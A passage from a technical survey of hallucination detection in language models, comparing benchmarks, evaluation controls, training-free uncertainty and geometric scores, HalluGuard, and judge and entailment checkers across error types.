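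Benchmarks differ in their typology, meaning the distinctions their labels make. HaluEval labels only whether a response is hallucinated. RAGTruth distinguishes contradictions of the source from unsupported additions, and obvious cases of each from subtle ones. Other benchmarks have categories for particular tasks, such as a wrong tense or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. From yes/no labels alone, researchers can't tell which types of error a detector missed.

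Detectors can be scored on whole responses, claims, or short stretches of text called spans. With spans, the result can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Belikova and Rykov took 154 outputs in which several people had marked the hallucinated text, and scored one person's marks against everyone else's, as if a detector had made them. The reference was either the characters that a majority of the others had marked or the characters that at least one of them had marked. Under a measure that gives credit only for identical boundaries, the score fell from 0.29 with the majority reference to 0.07 with the broader one. Under their own measure, which gives credit for any span lying wholly inside a marked region, it rose from 0.41 to 0.75. They point out that a detector could get a perfect score on their measure by marking a single character inside each hallucinated region.

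They conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if all these choices are compatible enough. We can't infer from an AUROC of 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.70 on another that the second contains harder types of error.

### OpenHalDet from start to finish

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) keep most of these choices fixed while varying the task. Their benchmark covers 17 datasets, including trivia, questions about a passage, summaries, maths, code, tool use and multilingual reading. They ran all 17 on four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, and seven on a larger Llama model.

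First, each model answers every question once and gives five further answers, with some randomness, for the detectors that compare samples. The software stores these answers with their token probabilities and hidden states. All detectors work from the same stored material, so none can do better just because its developers used an easier prompt. This is a post-hoc test, since the detectors work on complete answers and the standard hidden-state input is an average over all the tokens in an answer.

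GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then labels each answer by comparing it with a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset has them, known wrong ones. It does not assign an error type. One example in its instructions is the question of who is the richest person who didn't finish high school. The acceptable answer is Amancio Ortega, and the known wrong answers include Bill Gates, so the model should label a response naming Gates as a hallucination.

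The judge has a third label, "abstention", for answers in which the model says it doesn't know. Li, Fang and colleagues exclude these from the scoring, which is reasonable because they are neither true nor false, but a deployed monitor will encounter them and may flag them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates several detectors, counts refusals as hallucinations. A detector that gives high scores to "I don't know" would gain from that rule but not from OpenHalDet's, which leaves those answers out.

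The researchers then split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and compare 16 detectors. The results below are for four of them on Llama-3.1-8B. SAPLMA is a probe, perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the tokens, and SelfCheckGPT measures how much the five extra answers disagree with the main one. For "stated confidence", the model rates its own answer from 0 to 1.

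| AUROC | Question answering | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use | Average of 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

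Trained probes had the highest average on all four models, with SAPLMA first on two and a similar probe called MIND first on the other two. Not every method that used hidden states did well, however. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, MIND averaged 0.75, but CCS, which also uses hidden states, averaged only 0.57. On that model, the group averages for methods using text, probabilities and internal states were all about 0.66. Running times differed far more. In a separate measurement on four datasets, perplexity took 4.5 seconds to process up to 100 examples, while SelfCheckGPT took about 444 seconds, almost all of it spent generating extra answers.

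The columns in OpenHalDet's results are tasks, not error types, and a wrong maths solution could contain a false premise, a bad inference or a misread question. Li, Fang and colleagues also tested the trained probes on datasets that had supplied labelled training examples, so no column represents an unseen type. The last column averages the AUROCs of the individual datasets instead of calculating one AUROC from the pooled outputs, so a high average doesn't mean that one threshold would work on every dataset. In the example of the summaries and maths problems, the average would be 1.00 and the pooled AUROC 0.75.

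The reported figures also somewhat overstate the performance of weak detectors. Li, Fang and colleagues use the full test set to decide whether a high or a low score indicates hallucination. A detector that ranks answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42, can therefore be reported as 0.58. No figure in their main tables is below 0.50. But anyone using a monitor must choose the direction in advance. The overstatement is largest on small test sets such as HumanEval, which has 33 scored answers from Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.53 on those answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.77.

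### What the test data should be like

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven requirements for a detection benchmark. The benchmark's errors should arise naturally, people should verify its test labels, and its source texts should be long. It should provide training labels that contain realistic mistakes. It should also include both contradictions and unsupported additions, use several language models, and cover several subject areas. None of the 23 existing benchmarks the paper examines meets all seven requirements.

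The TRIVIA+ dataset contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions with source texts that average 9,300 characters. To target likely errors, it includes only questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Up to six annotators labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as unfaithful if any of its sentences did. Even with training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

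The case for testing detectors on natural errors rests on how much lower they score than on synthetic ones. A language model fine-tuned as a detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where another model had written the hallucinations on request. Trained and tested on RAGTruth, it reached 0.67, and on TRIVIA+ 0.66. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic errors being easy to tell apart from correct answers, and a plot of the texts supports them. The origin of the errors probably explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the benchmarks also differ in text length and in the share of errors. HaluEval's source texts average only 344 characters, and on TRIVIA+ the same detector's F1 fell from 0.73 for texts under 1,000 characters to 0.50 for texts over 5,000. F1 also depends on the share of errors. Flagging every answer would score 0.67 on HaluEval, where half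 the answers are hallucinated, but about 0.52 on TRIVIA+, where 35% are.

Wrong labels in the test data can raise or lower a detector's score. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector has a measured accuracy of 85%, while a detector that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labeller gets 100%. Scores on TRIVIA+ shifted in a similar way. A judge with a few worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels. Its F1 rose to 0.93 against labels from a language model, which agreed with the human labels only 75% of the time, and fell to 0.61 against human labels with 15% flipped at random.

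This is a reason for caution about any benchmark labelled by a judge model, including OpenHalDet. OpenHalDet's labels may well be better, though, because its judge, GPT-4o-mini, is given reference answers, while the labelling model on TRIVIA+ had only the source text.

Wrong training labels did less damage, lowering the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Systematic and random mistakes had about the same effect in this experiment, although Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues write in their introduction that systematic mistakes, unlike random ones, hurt detection significantly.

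A benchmark could meet all seven requirements without including any reasoning or instruction errors, because contradictions and unsupported additions are both faithfulness errors. This gap matters when the type of error is unknown.

### A checklist of controls

Before taking a score as evidence of type-agnostic detection, a reader can check whether the researchers did the following:

- Compare the detector with simple baselines. These should include flagging everything, flagging by task alone, and a basic linear probe. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend the last two. A complicated method that can't beat them has not earned its complexity.

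- Control for length. In the 15,443 pairs of answers that Chen, Zhu and Wang analysed, hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, so a detector could do well by counting words. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple length measures rival some sophisticated detectors. One remedy is to compute AUROC separately for answers of similar length, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does. Its detector scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in each of four length bands.

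- Look for templates and wording that give away the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, measured how closely the words of each answer matched the reference answer, and this alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The measure needs the reference, so it isn't a usable detector, and correct answers copied from the reference will match it by construction. A fairer check is to train a classifier on the words of the responses alone. Correct and hallucinated outputs should also share the same prompt format and, if possible, come from the same model.

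- Check the labels with a method unlike the detector. *The Illusion of Progress* compared labels based on word overlap with labels from a judge, which agreed better with human annotators. For Mistral-7B on a set of search questions, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.85 with the first and 0.58 with the second.

- Match the correct outputs to the errors. Each type of error needs correct outputs from the same tasks, and enough examples for a useful confidence interval.

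- Repeat the experiment with shuffled labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did this 30 times for every high score. The AUROC should drop to about 0.5, and if it doesn't, information is leaking from the test data into the detector.

- Fix the settings, the direction of the score and the threshold before testing. In the ten-response example from the first section, a threshold of 0.45 gave an F1 of 0.67, but someone who looked at the scores first could choose 0.55 and report 0.75. For an unseen type, the threshold can't depend on examples of that type. A developer can instead set it on separate correct outputs, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of them, and then report recall for each type at that one threshold, along with the false positive rate on the test's own correct outputs.

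## Training-free scores compared across error types

Training-free scores seem suited to catching an unseen type of error because they need no labelled examples of it. But each score is based on an assumption about how errors differ from correct output, and it will miss errors that don't fit that assumption. Nearly all the experiments below score finished text, so they show how well a score detects different types of error but not how early it can detect them.

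### Token probability

The simplest score is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which Zeng and colleagues write as

U(y | x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x)

For each of the T tokens in the response, the detector takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. It then averages these logarithms and reverses the sign to get U. Perplexity is e raised to the power U, so it ranks responses in the same order as U.

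Averaging over tokens can hide a short mistake. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, 19 with probability 0.95 and a wrong year with probability 0.10. Its average negative log-probability is 0.16, lower than the 0.22 of a correct sentence whose tokens all have probability 0.80.

A bigger weakness is that the score only measures how unlikely the words were according to the model. If the model has firmly learned that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1947, it will give "1947" a high probability, and the score will miss the error. The same happens when a summary follows what the model learned in training instead of the leaflet. An unwanted third sentence can also consist entirely of likely words. The score raises false alarms on correct answers in unusual wording, because the model divides its probability among many ways of saying the same thing.

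### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with the problem of wording. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and rescale the totals to sum to 1, which gives p(c). Without access to probabilities, use each group's share of the samples.
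4. Compute SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

If six of ten answers give 1937, three give 1933 and one gives 1947, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten give 1947, it is 0, exactly as it would be if all ten were right. Semantic entropy should therefore miss any mistake that the model repeats, whether it is a false belief or the same bad inference every time. (The entropy of the next-token probabilities, which a monitor can read while the model writes, is a different quantity.)

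The score also works less well on long outputs. Two summaries of the same leaflet rarely imply each other because each leaves out something different. If every sample therefore forms its own group, the score is close to its maximum whether the summaries are good or bad.

### Agreement between samples

Agreement scores skip the grouping and average the similarity of every pair among K samples:

A = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

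Low agreement between the main response and extra samples suggests a hallucination. The similarity function can measure shared words or closeness of meaning. "It opened in 1937" and "It opened in 1947" share three of their four words, so a word-overlap measure gives them a high agreement score even though they contradict each other. A common version of SelfCheckGPT instead uses a small language model to estimate how likely each extra sample is to contradict each sentence of the main response, and averages the results.

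Like semantic entropy, these scores miss mistakes that a model repeats. They also give false alarms when a question has several right answers. For example, a model asked to name a bridge in San Francisco can give two different correct answers.

### Geometry of hidden states and attention

Geometric scores need only one response. The detector runs the text through the model and collects the hidden states of its m tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix H. The matrix G = HHᵀ then records how similar each token's hidden state is to every other's, and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_m measure how widely the states spread. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, compare three such scores:

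- Hidden score = (1/m) × Σ log λᵢ
- Matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues
- Attention score = the average of log a_jj over all tokens j and all attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention), where a_jj is the weight that token j gives to itself

If two tokens have hidden states of length 1 at right angles to each other, both eigenvalues are 1, the hidden score is 0, and the matrix entropy is 0.69. If the two states point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, the hidden score falls to −0.51, and the matrix entropy falls to 0.33. In earlier work, hallucinations were associated with more widely spread hidden states and higher attention scores.

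These formulas contain no fact, source document or instruction, so it is hard to predict which errors they will miss. A wrong digit in a date should change the scores little, while repetition, a change of subject or an unusual length should change them a lot.

### An early test in machine translation

Translation researchers faced the problem of unknown error types before chatbots were common. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) requires a detector to flag hallucinations "regardless of their specific type", since nobody knows the type during detection. The paper calls this "on-the-fly" detection, meaning that the detector has no reference translation to compare with, although it still reads the complete output.

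The 3,415 German-to-English translations contain natural errors that people had labelled. Fully detached translations have nothing to do with the source sentence, strongly detached ones have little to do with it, and oscillatory ones repeat words or phrases by mistake.

At each step, the translation model spreads its attention over the source words. Guerreiro and colleagues average this over all steps, which gives each of the n source words a share πᵢ. Their first score, Wass-to-Unif, measures how far these shares are from equal:

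Wass-to-Unif = ½ × Σ |πᵢ − 1/n|

For four source words with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the Wass-to-Unif score is 0.45. The second score, Wass-to-Data, compares the shares with those from good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances. Wass-Combo uses Wass-to-Unif when that score is extremely high and Wass-to-Data otherwise. None of the three scores requires labelled hallucinations.

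| AUROC | All types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Token probability and Wass-to-Data miss different errors, although their pooled scores are similar. Token probability should miss repetition, for example, because a phrase that has just appeared twice is likely to appear again. Wass-Combo covers more types than either of its parts, but to catch 90% of all hallucinations it must also flag 48% of the other translations. LaBSE, a separate model trained on billions of sentences to match translations with their sources, did better on every type except oscillation.

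In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) repeated the analysis at all six decoder layers. On fully detached translations, their version of Wass-to-Unif had an AUROC of 0.58 at the first layer, above 0.93 at the next four and 0.75 at the last. At the last layer, it was worse than guessing on the other two error types, with 0.46 for strong detachment and 0.37 for repetition. Wass-to-Data did not show this sharp drop.

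The two papers calculate Wass-to-Unif differently, however. Guerreiro and colleagues average the attention over all steps and then measure how uneven it is, while Onyshchuk and colleagues measure unevenness at each step and then average the results. Suppose a model translates a four-word sentence well in four steps, attending to a single, different source word at each step. The 2022 score is 0 because the four words receive equal attention overall, but the 2026 score is high because attention is concentrated at every step. This probably explains part of the reversal at the last layer, where attention is most concentrated even in good translations. The 2026 paper also contradicts itself. Its method section treats low concentration as the warning sign, but its results, like the 2022 paper, link hallucination to high concentration.

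Another score, routing consistency, measures how often the model returns to the same source word. It reached 0.96 on fully detached translations, the best result in the study, but 0.67 on strongly detached ones and 0.51 on repetitions.

Onyshchuk and colleagues then tried the attention method on news summaries, where the errors are faithfulness errors. Its balanced accuracy was about 57% on one dataset and 58% on another, even though they chose the threshold on the test data. A checker trained for the task reached 70% and 74%. They explain that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate them. For example, a model could attend to "closes at 9 p.m." in the leaflet and still write "open all night".

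### Five faults that move the scores in different directions

Yeats and colleagues tested their three geometric scores on faults they introduced into correct answers to questions on multiplication, historical dates and the number of times a word appears in a list. They changed the number, added a hedge such as "probably", swapped in the answer to a different question, repeated the response with conflicting numbers, or cut it short. They then ran the responses through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not generated any of them.

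The results below are for the most severe version of each fault, with all three subjects together.

| AUROC | Wrong number | Hedged | Answer to another question | Repeated with conflicts | Cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means that the hidden score ranked almost every conflicting response below the correct ones. A developer who knew the fault in advance could reverse the score and reach 0.97. But the same reversal would lower the AUROC for responses cut short from 0.83 to 0.17, so neither direction works for both faults. Each figure also comes from the layer, out of the model's 32, with the highest AUROC for that fault, and a developer couldn't pick that layer without knowing the fault.

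Length probably explains much of this pattern, since repetition makes a response longer and cutting makes it shorter. Matrix entropy can't exceed log m, so longer texts can reach higher values. Each token in a longer text also has more earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention to itself tends to fall, which lowers the attention score. Repeated text adds nearly identical hidden states, which lowers the hidden score. All three effects match the signs in the table. Comparing responses of equal length would show how much of the pattern remains.

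Two of the faults aren't necessarily hallucinations. "Probably 2438" is a correct answer to 46 × 53, and a response that stops early may contain nothing false. Changing the number does create a factual or reasoning error, and the scores did worst on this fault.

The training-free scores generally did better within a single subject. On the most severe wrong numbers, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 for multiplication, 0.69 for dates and 0.53 for counting, compared with 0.57 when the three were pooled. Scores differ more between correct answers in different subjects than between right and wrong answers in the same subject, so a pooled ranking mostly sorts responses by subject.

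To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues compare each response with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, compute the score f for each copy, and take the mean μ and standard deviation s of the six results. The normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / s

A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, but there is no reason to expect this of a wrong answer. On the mildest wrong numbers, with all subjects combined, the AUROC rose from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score.

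The gain is large, but the method requires knowing in advance where the error would be and how to alter it. Yeats and colleagues tested it only on wrong numbers. The normalised score could well pass a response that correctly answers a different question, because the response's number is right for the question it restates. If a response is one sentence too long, it isn't clear what the altered copies would be. The normalisation removes the differences between subjects by making the detector specific to one type of error.

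### Mistakes that survive rephrasing

The formulas suggest that repetition matters more than error type for scores based on sampling. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, come close to testing this by asking each question again in different ways. They use up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and several sampling settings, and sort wrong answers into three groups:

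- In a semantic illusion, at least one version of the question produces the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
- In a confabulation, every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt.
- In expressed uncertainty, no version produces the right answer, but the model admits doubt at least once. Kim and colleagues don't count this as hallucination.

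In their 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions without supporting documents and applied seven uncertainty-based detectors. They labelled the errors twice. For the second labelling, they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", but still ran the detectors on the original question without the instruction.

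| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Without the invitation, the detectors missed confabulations no more often than semantic illusions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that detectors miss stable mistakes, because a confabulation needn't be stable. A model that hasn't learned when the bridge opened may answer 1947, then 1929, then 1951. All three answers are wrong, but the disagreement between them is easy to detect. Semantic illusions can be very stable. For the median question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama only 13%.

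Inviting the model to admit doubt removes most of the wavering cases from the confabulations. The detectors missed half of the remaining answers, which the model asserts despite that invitation. This fits the prediction better, but these cases make up only 4% of errors, and the miss rates of the seven detectors had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Miss rates also don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a perfect score.

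Detectors that use hidden states found confabulations more often than those that use the model's stated confidence. The stated-confidence detectors did best on expressed uncertainty, where the doubt is already in the text. The tests included SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy.

All of these errors are factual, so knowing in advance that an error will be factual would not be enough to choose which score a monitor should use.

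### Four causes and no overall winner

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) sort errors by cause. In one example, a prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, and the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. According to the researchers, the label's name pulls the model towards Clapton more strongly than the clue about the All-Stars pulls it away.

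They call this context distraction. The other three causes are wrong knowledge, where the model strongly favors a wrong answer; knowledge deficit, where it doesn't clearly favor any answer; and unstable inference, where it can find the right answer but doesn't do so reliably.

To assign a cause, they first test whether the model has the relevant knowledge, for example by asking about the underlying facts directly. If the model strongly prefers the right answer in this test, they repeat the original prompt six times. They classify the error as context distraction if five or six of the answers are wrong, and as unstable inference if two to four are. If the model strongly prefers the wrong answer in the knowledge test, they classify the error as wrong knowledge, and if it has no strong preference, as knowledge deficit. The exact rules differ between benchmarks. A monitor couldn't use this method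 to choose a detector, because it requires knowing the right answer.

The table combines their breakdown of errors with detector results for Llama-3.1-8B. ScientistQA asks the model to choose between two scientists, GSM8K contains maths problems, and DROP asks questions about a passage. A small share of errors fitted none of the four causes.

| | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
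| **Share of errors** | | | | |
| Wrong knowledge | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Knowledge deficit | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Context distraction | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Unstable inference | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| **AUROC** | | | | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Best trained classifier on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
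| Keyword removal | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Best evidence checker | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

No family of methods performs best on every dataset. The evidence checker performs best on ScientistQA, where it has the scientists' full profiles, but is close to chance on maths. The training-free scores are not the best on any dataset, although SelfCheckGPT comes close on GSM8K.

Tong and colleagues' own method, keyword removal, requires training. It blanks out each keyword in the prompt and measures how much the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. It then deletes an influential keyword and repeats the process with the rest. Deleting the misleading keyword often brings back the right answer if the original answer was wrong, while deletion tends to leave the model without a clear preference if the original was right. A classifier trained on labelled answers distinguishes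 these patterns. It scored 0.71 on DROP when trained on TriviaQA, compared with 0.92 when trained on DROP itself.

Tong and colleagues argue that the mix of error causes helps explain which detector performs best. The strongest evidence is a comparison within ScientistQA. When they keep only questions the model has the knowledge to answer, context distraction rises from 35% to 57% of errors, and the AUROC of keyword removal rises from 0.79 to 0.91.

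The explanation fits differences between benchmarks less well. Keyword removal scores highest on TriviaQA, where context distraction causes only 11% of errors, though it should do best on errors of that type. Both uncertainty scores in the table do better on TriviaQA, where wrong knowledge causes 48% of errors, than on ScientistQA, where it causes 5%, though they should do badly on those errors. These results don't refute the explanation, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways, but AUROCs for whole benchmarks can't establish it either.

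Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both compare samples, but on GSM8K semantic entropy scored 0.50 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.79. The details of the calculation can therefore matter as much as the family of methods. One possible reason for the gap is that worked solutions to a maths problem rarely imply each other in full, so semantic entropy would put nearly every sample in its own group.

SelfCheckGPT and keyword removal together reached 0.82 on GSM8K, compared with 0.78 and 0.73 separately in the same experiment. Combining them brought no gain on ScientistQA.

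### HalluGuard's split into two kinds of error

Zeng and colleagues designed HalluGuard to cover two kinds of error with one training-free score. They distinguish data-driven errors, which come from faulty or missing knowledge, from reasoning-driven errors, which arise as the model works through a problem.

Let u* represent the meaning of the correct answer as a list of numbers, and let u represent the meaning of the answer that the model gave. Let ū be the average over all the answers that the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Then

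‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − ū‖ + ‖u − ū‖

The left side is the size of the error. On the right, ‖u* − ū‖ is a bias, the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer. Zeng and colleagues call this the data-driven term. The other term, ‖u − ū‖, is a spread, the distance from the model's average answer to the answer it gave, and they call it the reasoning-driven term.

The inequality holds for any three points, so it is no evidence that the two terms match the two kinds of error. Simple examples with years suggest that they don't:

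- A model knows that the bridge opened in 1937 but always calculates the fiftieth anniversary as 1997 instead of 1987. The bias is 10 years and the spread is 0, so this pure reasoning error falls entirely into the data-driven term.
- A model doesn't know when the bridge opened and guesses 1927, 1937 or 1947 with equal probability. Its average answer is 1937, so the bias is 0. If it answers 1947, this factual error falls entirely into the reasoning-driven term.

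The split separates repeated mistakes from varying ones, which is closer to the distinction Kim and colleagues sought to draw than to the one between facts and reasoning. The paper itself classifies detectors inconsistently. Its introduction lists perplexity and semantic entropy as methods for reasoning-driven errors and SelfCheckGPT as a method for data-driven ones, but the next section reverses them.

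Zeng and colleagues then derive an upper limit for each term. The limit for the spread grows exponentially with the length of the response, which would make long chains of reasoning especially risky. It also shrinks towards zero as the number of sampled answers, K, increases. That can be true of an average of K answers, but they define u as the meaning of a single answer. Drawing more samples doesn't bring that answer closer to the average, so the limit can't hold in general.

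### Whether the parts of the score agree

Those limits are too expensive to compute for a large model, so HalluGuard replaces them with a shorter formula:

HalluGuard = det(𝒦) + log σ_max − log κ²

The matrix 𝒦 comes from the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by how similarly each would change the model's weights during training. Here the inputs are slightly altered versions of the same material. The determinant det(𝒦) is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The quantity σ_max is the greatest factor by which any single generation step magnifies a small change in its input. Zeng and colleagues also train small calibration layers, without using labelled hallucinations, to make these numbers comparable between models.

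By their own reasoning, the parts of the formula point in different directions:

| Part of the score | When it is higher, the theory implies |
|---|---|
| det(𝒦) | The model can represent the right answer better, so less risk |
| log σ_max | Small disturbances grow faster, so more risk |
| −log κ² | κ is smaller and the model more stable, so less risk |

Suppose σ_max quadruples and κ doubles. Both changes should make hallucination more likely, but the first adds log 4 to the score and the second subtracts the same amount, so the score doesn't change. The formula may still separate good answers from bad ones in practice if one term dominates or the terms vary together. But the theory doesn't explain why adding the terms should work, or establish whether a high score means hallucination is more likely.

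### HalluGuard's results

Zeng and colleagues compare HalluGuard with 11 other detectors on ten benchmarks, using nine models from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to Llama2-70B. They report that it came first throughout. Its best AUROCs were 0.85 on RAGTruth, 0.82 on MATH-500 and 0.77 on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. (The main table labels the maths results "BBH", the name of another benchmark, but the caption and text attribute them to MATH-500.)

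They label answers as right or wrong in two ways, by word overlap with a reference answer and by a judge model. The choice makes a large difference on RAGTruth:

| AUROC on RAGTruth | Mistral-7B, word overlap | Mistral-7B, judge | QwQ-32B, word overlap | QwQ-32B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Inside | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
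| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Inside, the strongest competitor, measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers spread. With Mistral-7B, HalluGuard scores 0.07 higher than Inside when answers are labelled by word overlap, but the lead disappears with the judge's labels. *The Illusion of Progress* found that judge labels agreed better with human annotators than word overlap did, so the lower, judge-based figures are probably more reliable.

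MATH-500 is close to a test of reasoning errors alone, because they make up nearly all of its mistakes. The printed counts of 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual errors add up to 1,965, not 1,985. The "19" may be a misprint for 39, but at least 98% of the mistakes are reasoning errors either way. An AUROC of 0.82 on this benchmark is decent evidence that the score works on reasoning errors in maths, regardless of the theory's problems. Given what happened on RAGTruth, the evidence would be stronger with judge labels.

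HalluGuard can also guide a model before its answer is complete. Zeng and colleagues used it to choose between partial solutions on MATH-500, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.7% to 81.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best of the other detectors they tried. This experiment measured the accuracy of the final answers, not how early or reliably the score detects an error.

HalluGuard doesn't learn from labelled hallucinations, so it has no training set from which a type of error could be left out. But Zeng and colleagues designed its parts for two particular kinds of error. To check these parts, they measured how well det(𝒦) correlated with results on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages (0.84), and how well the other two parts together correlated with results on MATH-500 (0.88). They then reused both benchmarks in the evaluation.

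A test on ignored instructions would have been closer to a test on an unseen type. Two of the study's three "instruction-following" benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HaluEval, mostly test for false or unsupported statements. Only the third, Natural, involves following instructions, and the study doesn't count ignored instructions separately there. The study also calculates AUROC separately for each benchmark, so the results don't show whether one threshold would work for passages, maths and instructions alike.

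## Judges and evidence checkers compared across error types

Training-free scores measure a model's uncertainty or the shape of its hidden states. Judges and evidence checkers compare the text with other information, such as the leaflet, the user's prompt or an encyclopedia. A judge with all of these could in principle catch any of the four error types, while a checker can only catch errors that its evidence exposes. All the experiments below use finished text, so they test post-hoc detection.

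### How each method reaches a verdict

A judge receives the response, any supporting material and a question, and returns a verdict such as "yes" or "no". Developers can use a general-purpose model as it is or fine-tune one on labelled examples, as *HalluPeer* (2026) does with errors inserted into peer reviews. Some judges, such as the one Cherif tests in *HalluScan*, split the response into claims and decide whether each has support. The hallucination score in *HalluScan* is the share of unsupported claims.

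An entailment checker is usually a much smaller model, trained to decide whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. With "The walkway closes at 9 p.m." as the premise, the hypothesis "The walkway is open all night" is a contradiction, and "The bridge is orange" is neutral. Cherif's checker pairs each claim with the most relevant passage and computes

s = 1 − average of P(the passage implies the claim)

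Contradictions and neutral claims both raise this score, so it doesn't show whether the leaflet contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it.

A claim-by-claim verifier searches for its own evidence. Cherif's version retrieves five passages for each claim and calculates

support = highest value of P(the passage implies the claim) × relevance of the passage

The hallucination score is 1 minus the average support. If a passage confirms that the bridge opened in 1937 with an entailment probability of 0.95, but its relevance is only 0.6, the support for this true claim is at most 0.57 unless another passage scores higher. Because the formula takes the highest value, one web page with the wrong year can outweigh four with the right year.

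Averaging scores over claims can hide a single error, as averaging over tokens can. Some checkers avoid this by flagging the response if any sentence fails, but longer responses then raise more false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences, independently of one another, it will flag about 40% of correct ten-sentence summaries.

### What the evidence cannot reveal

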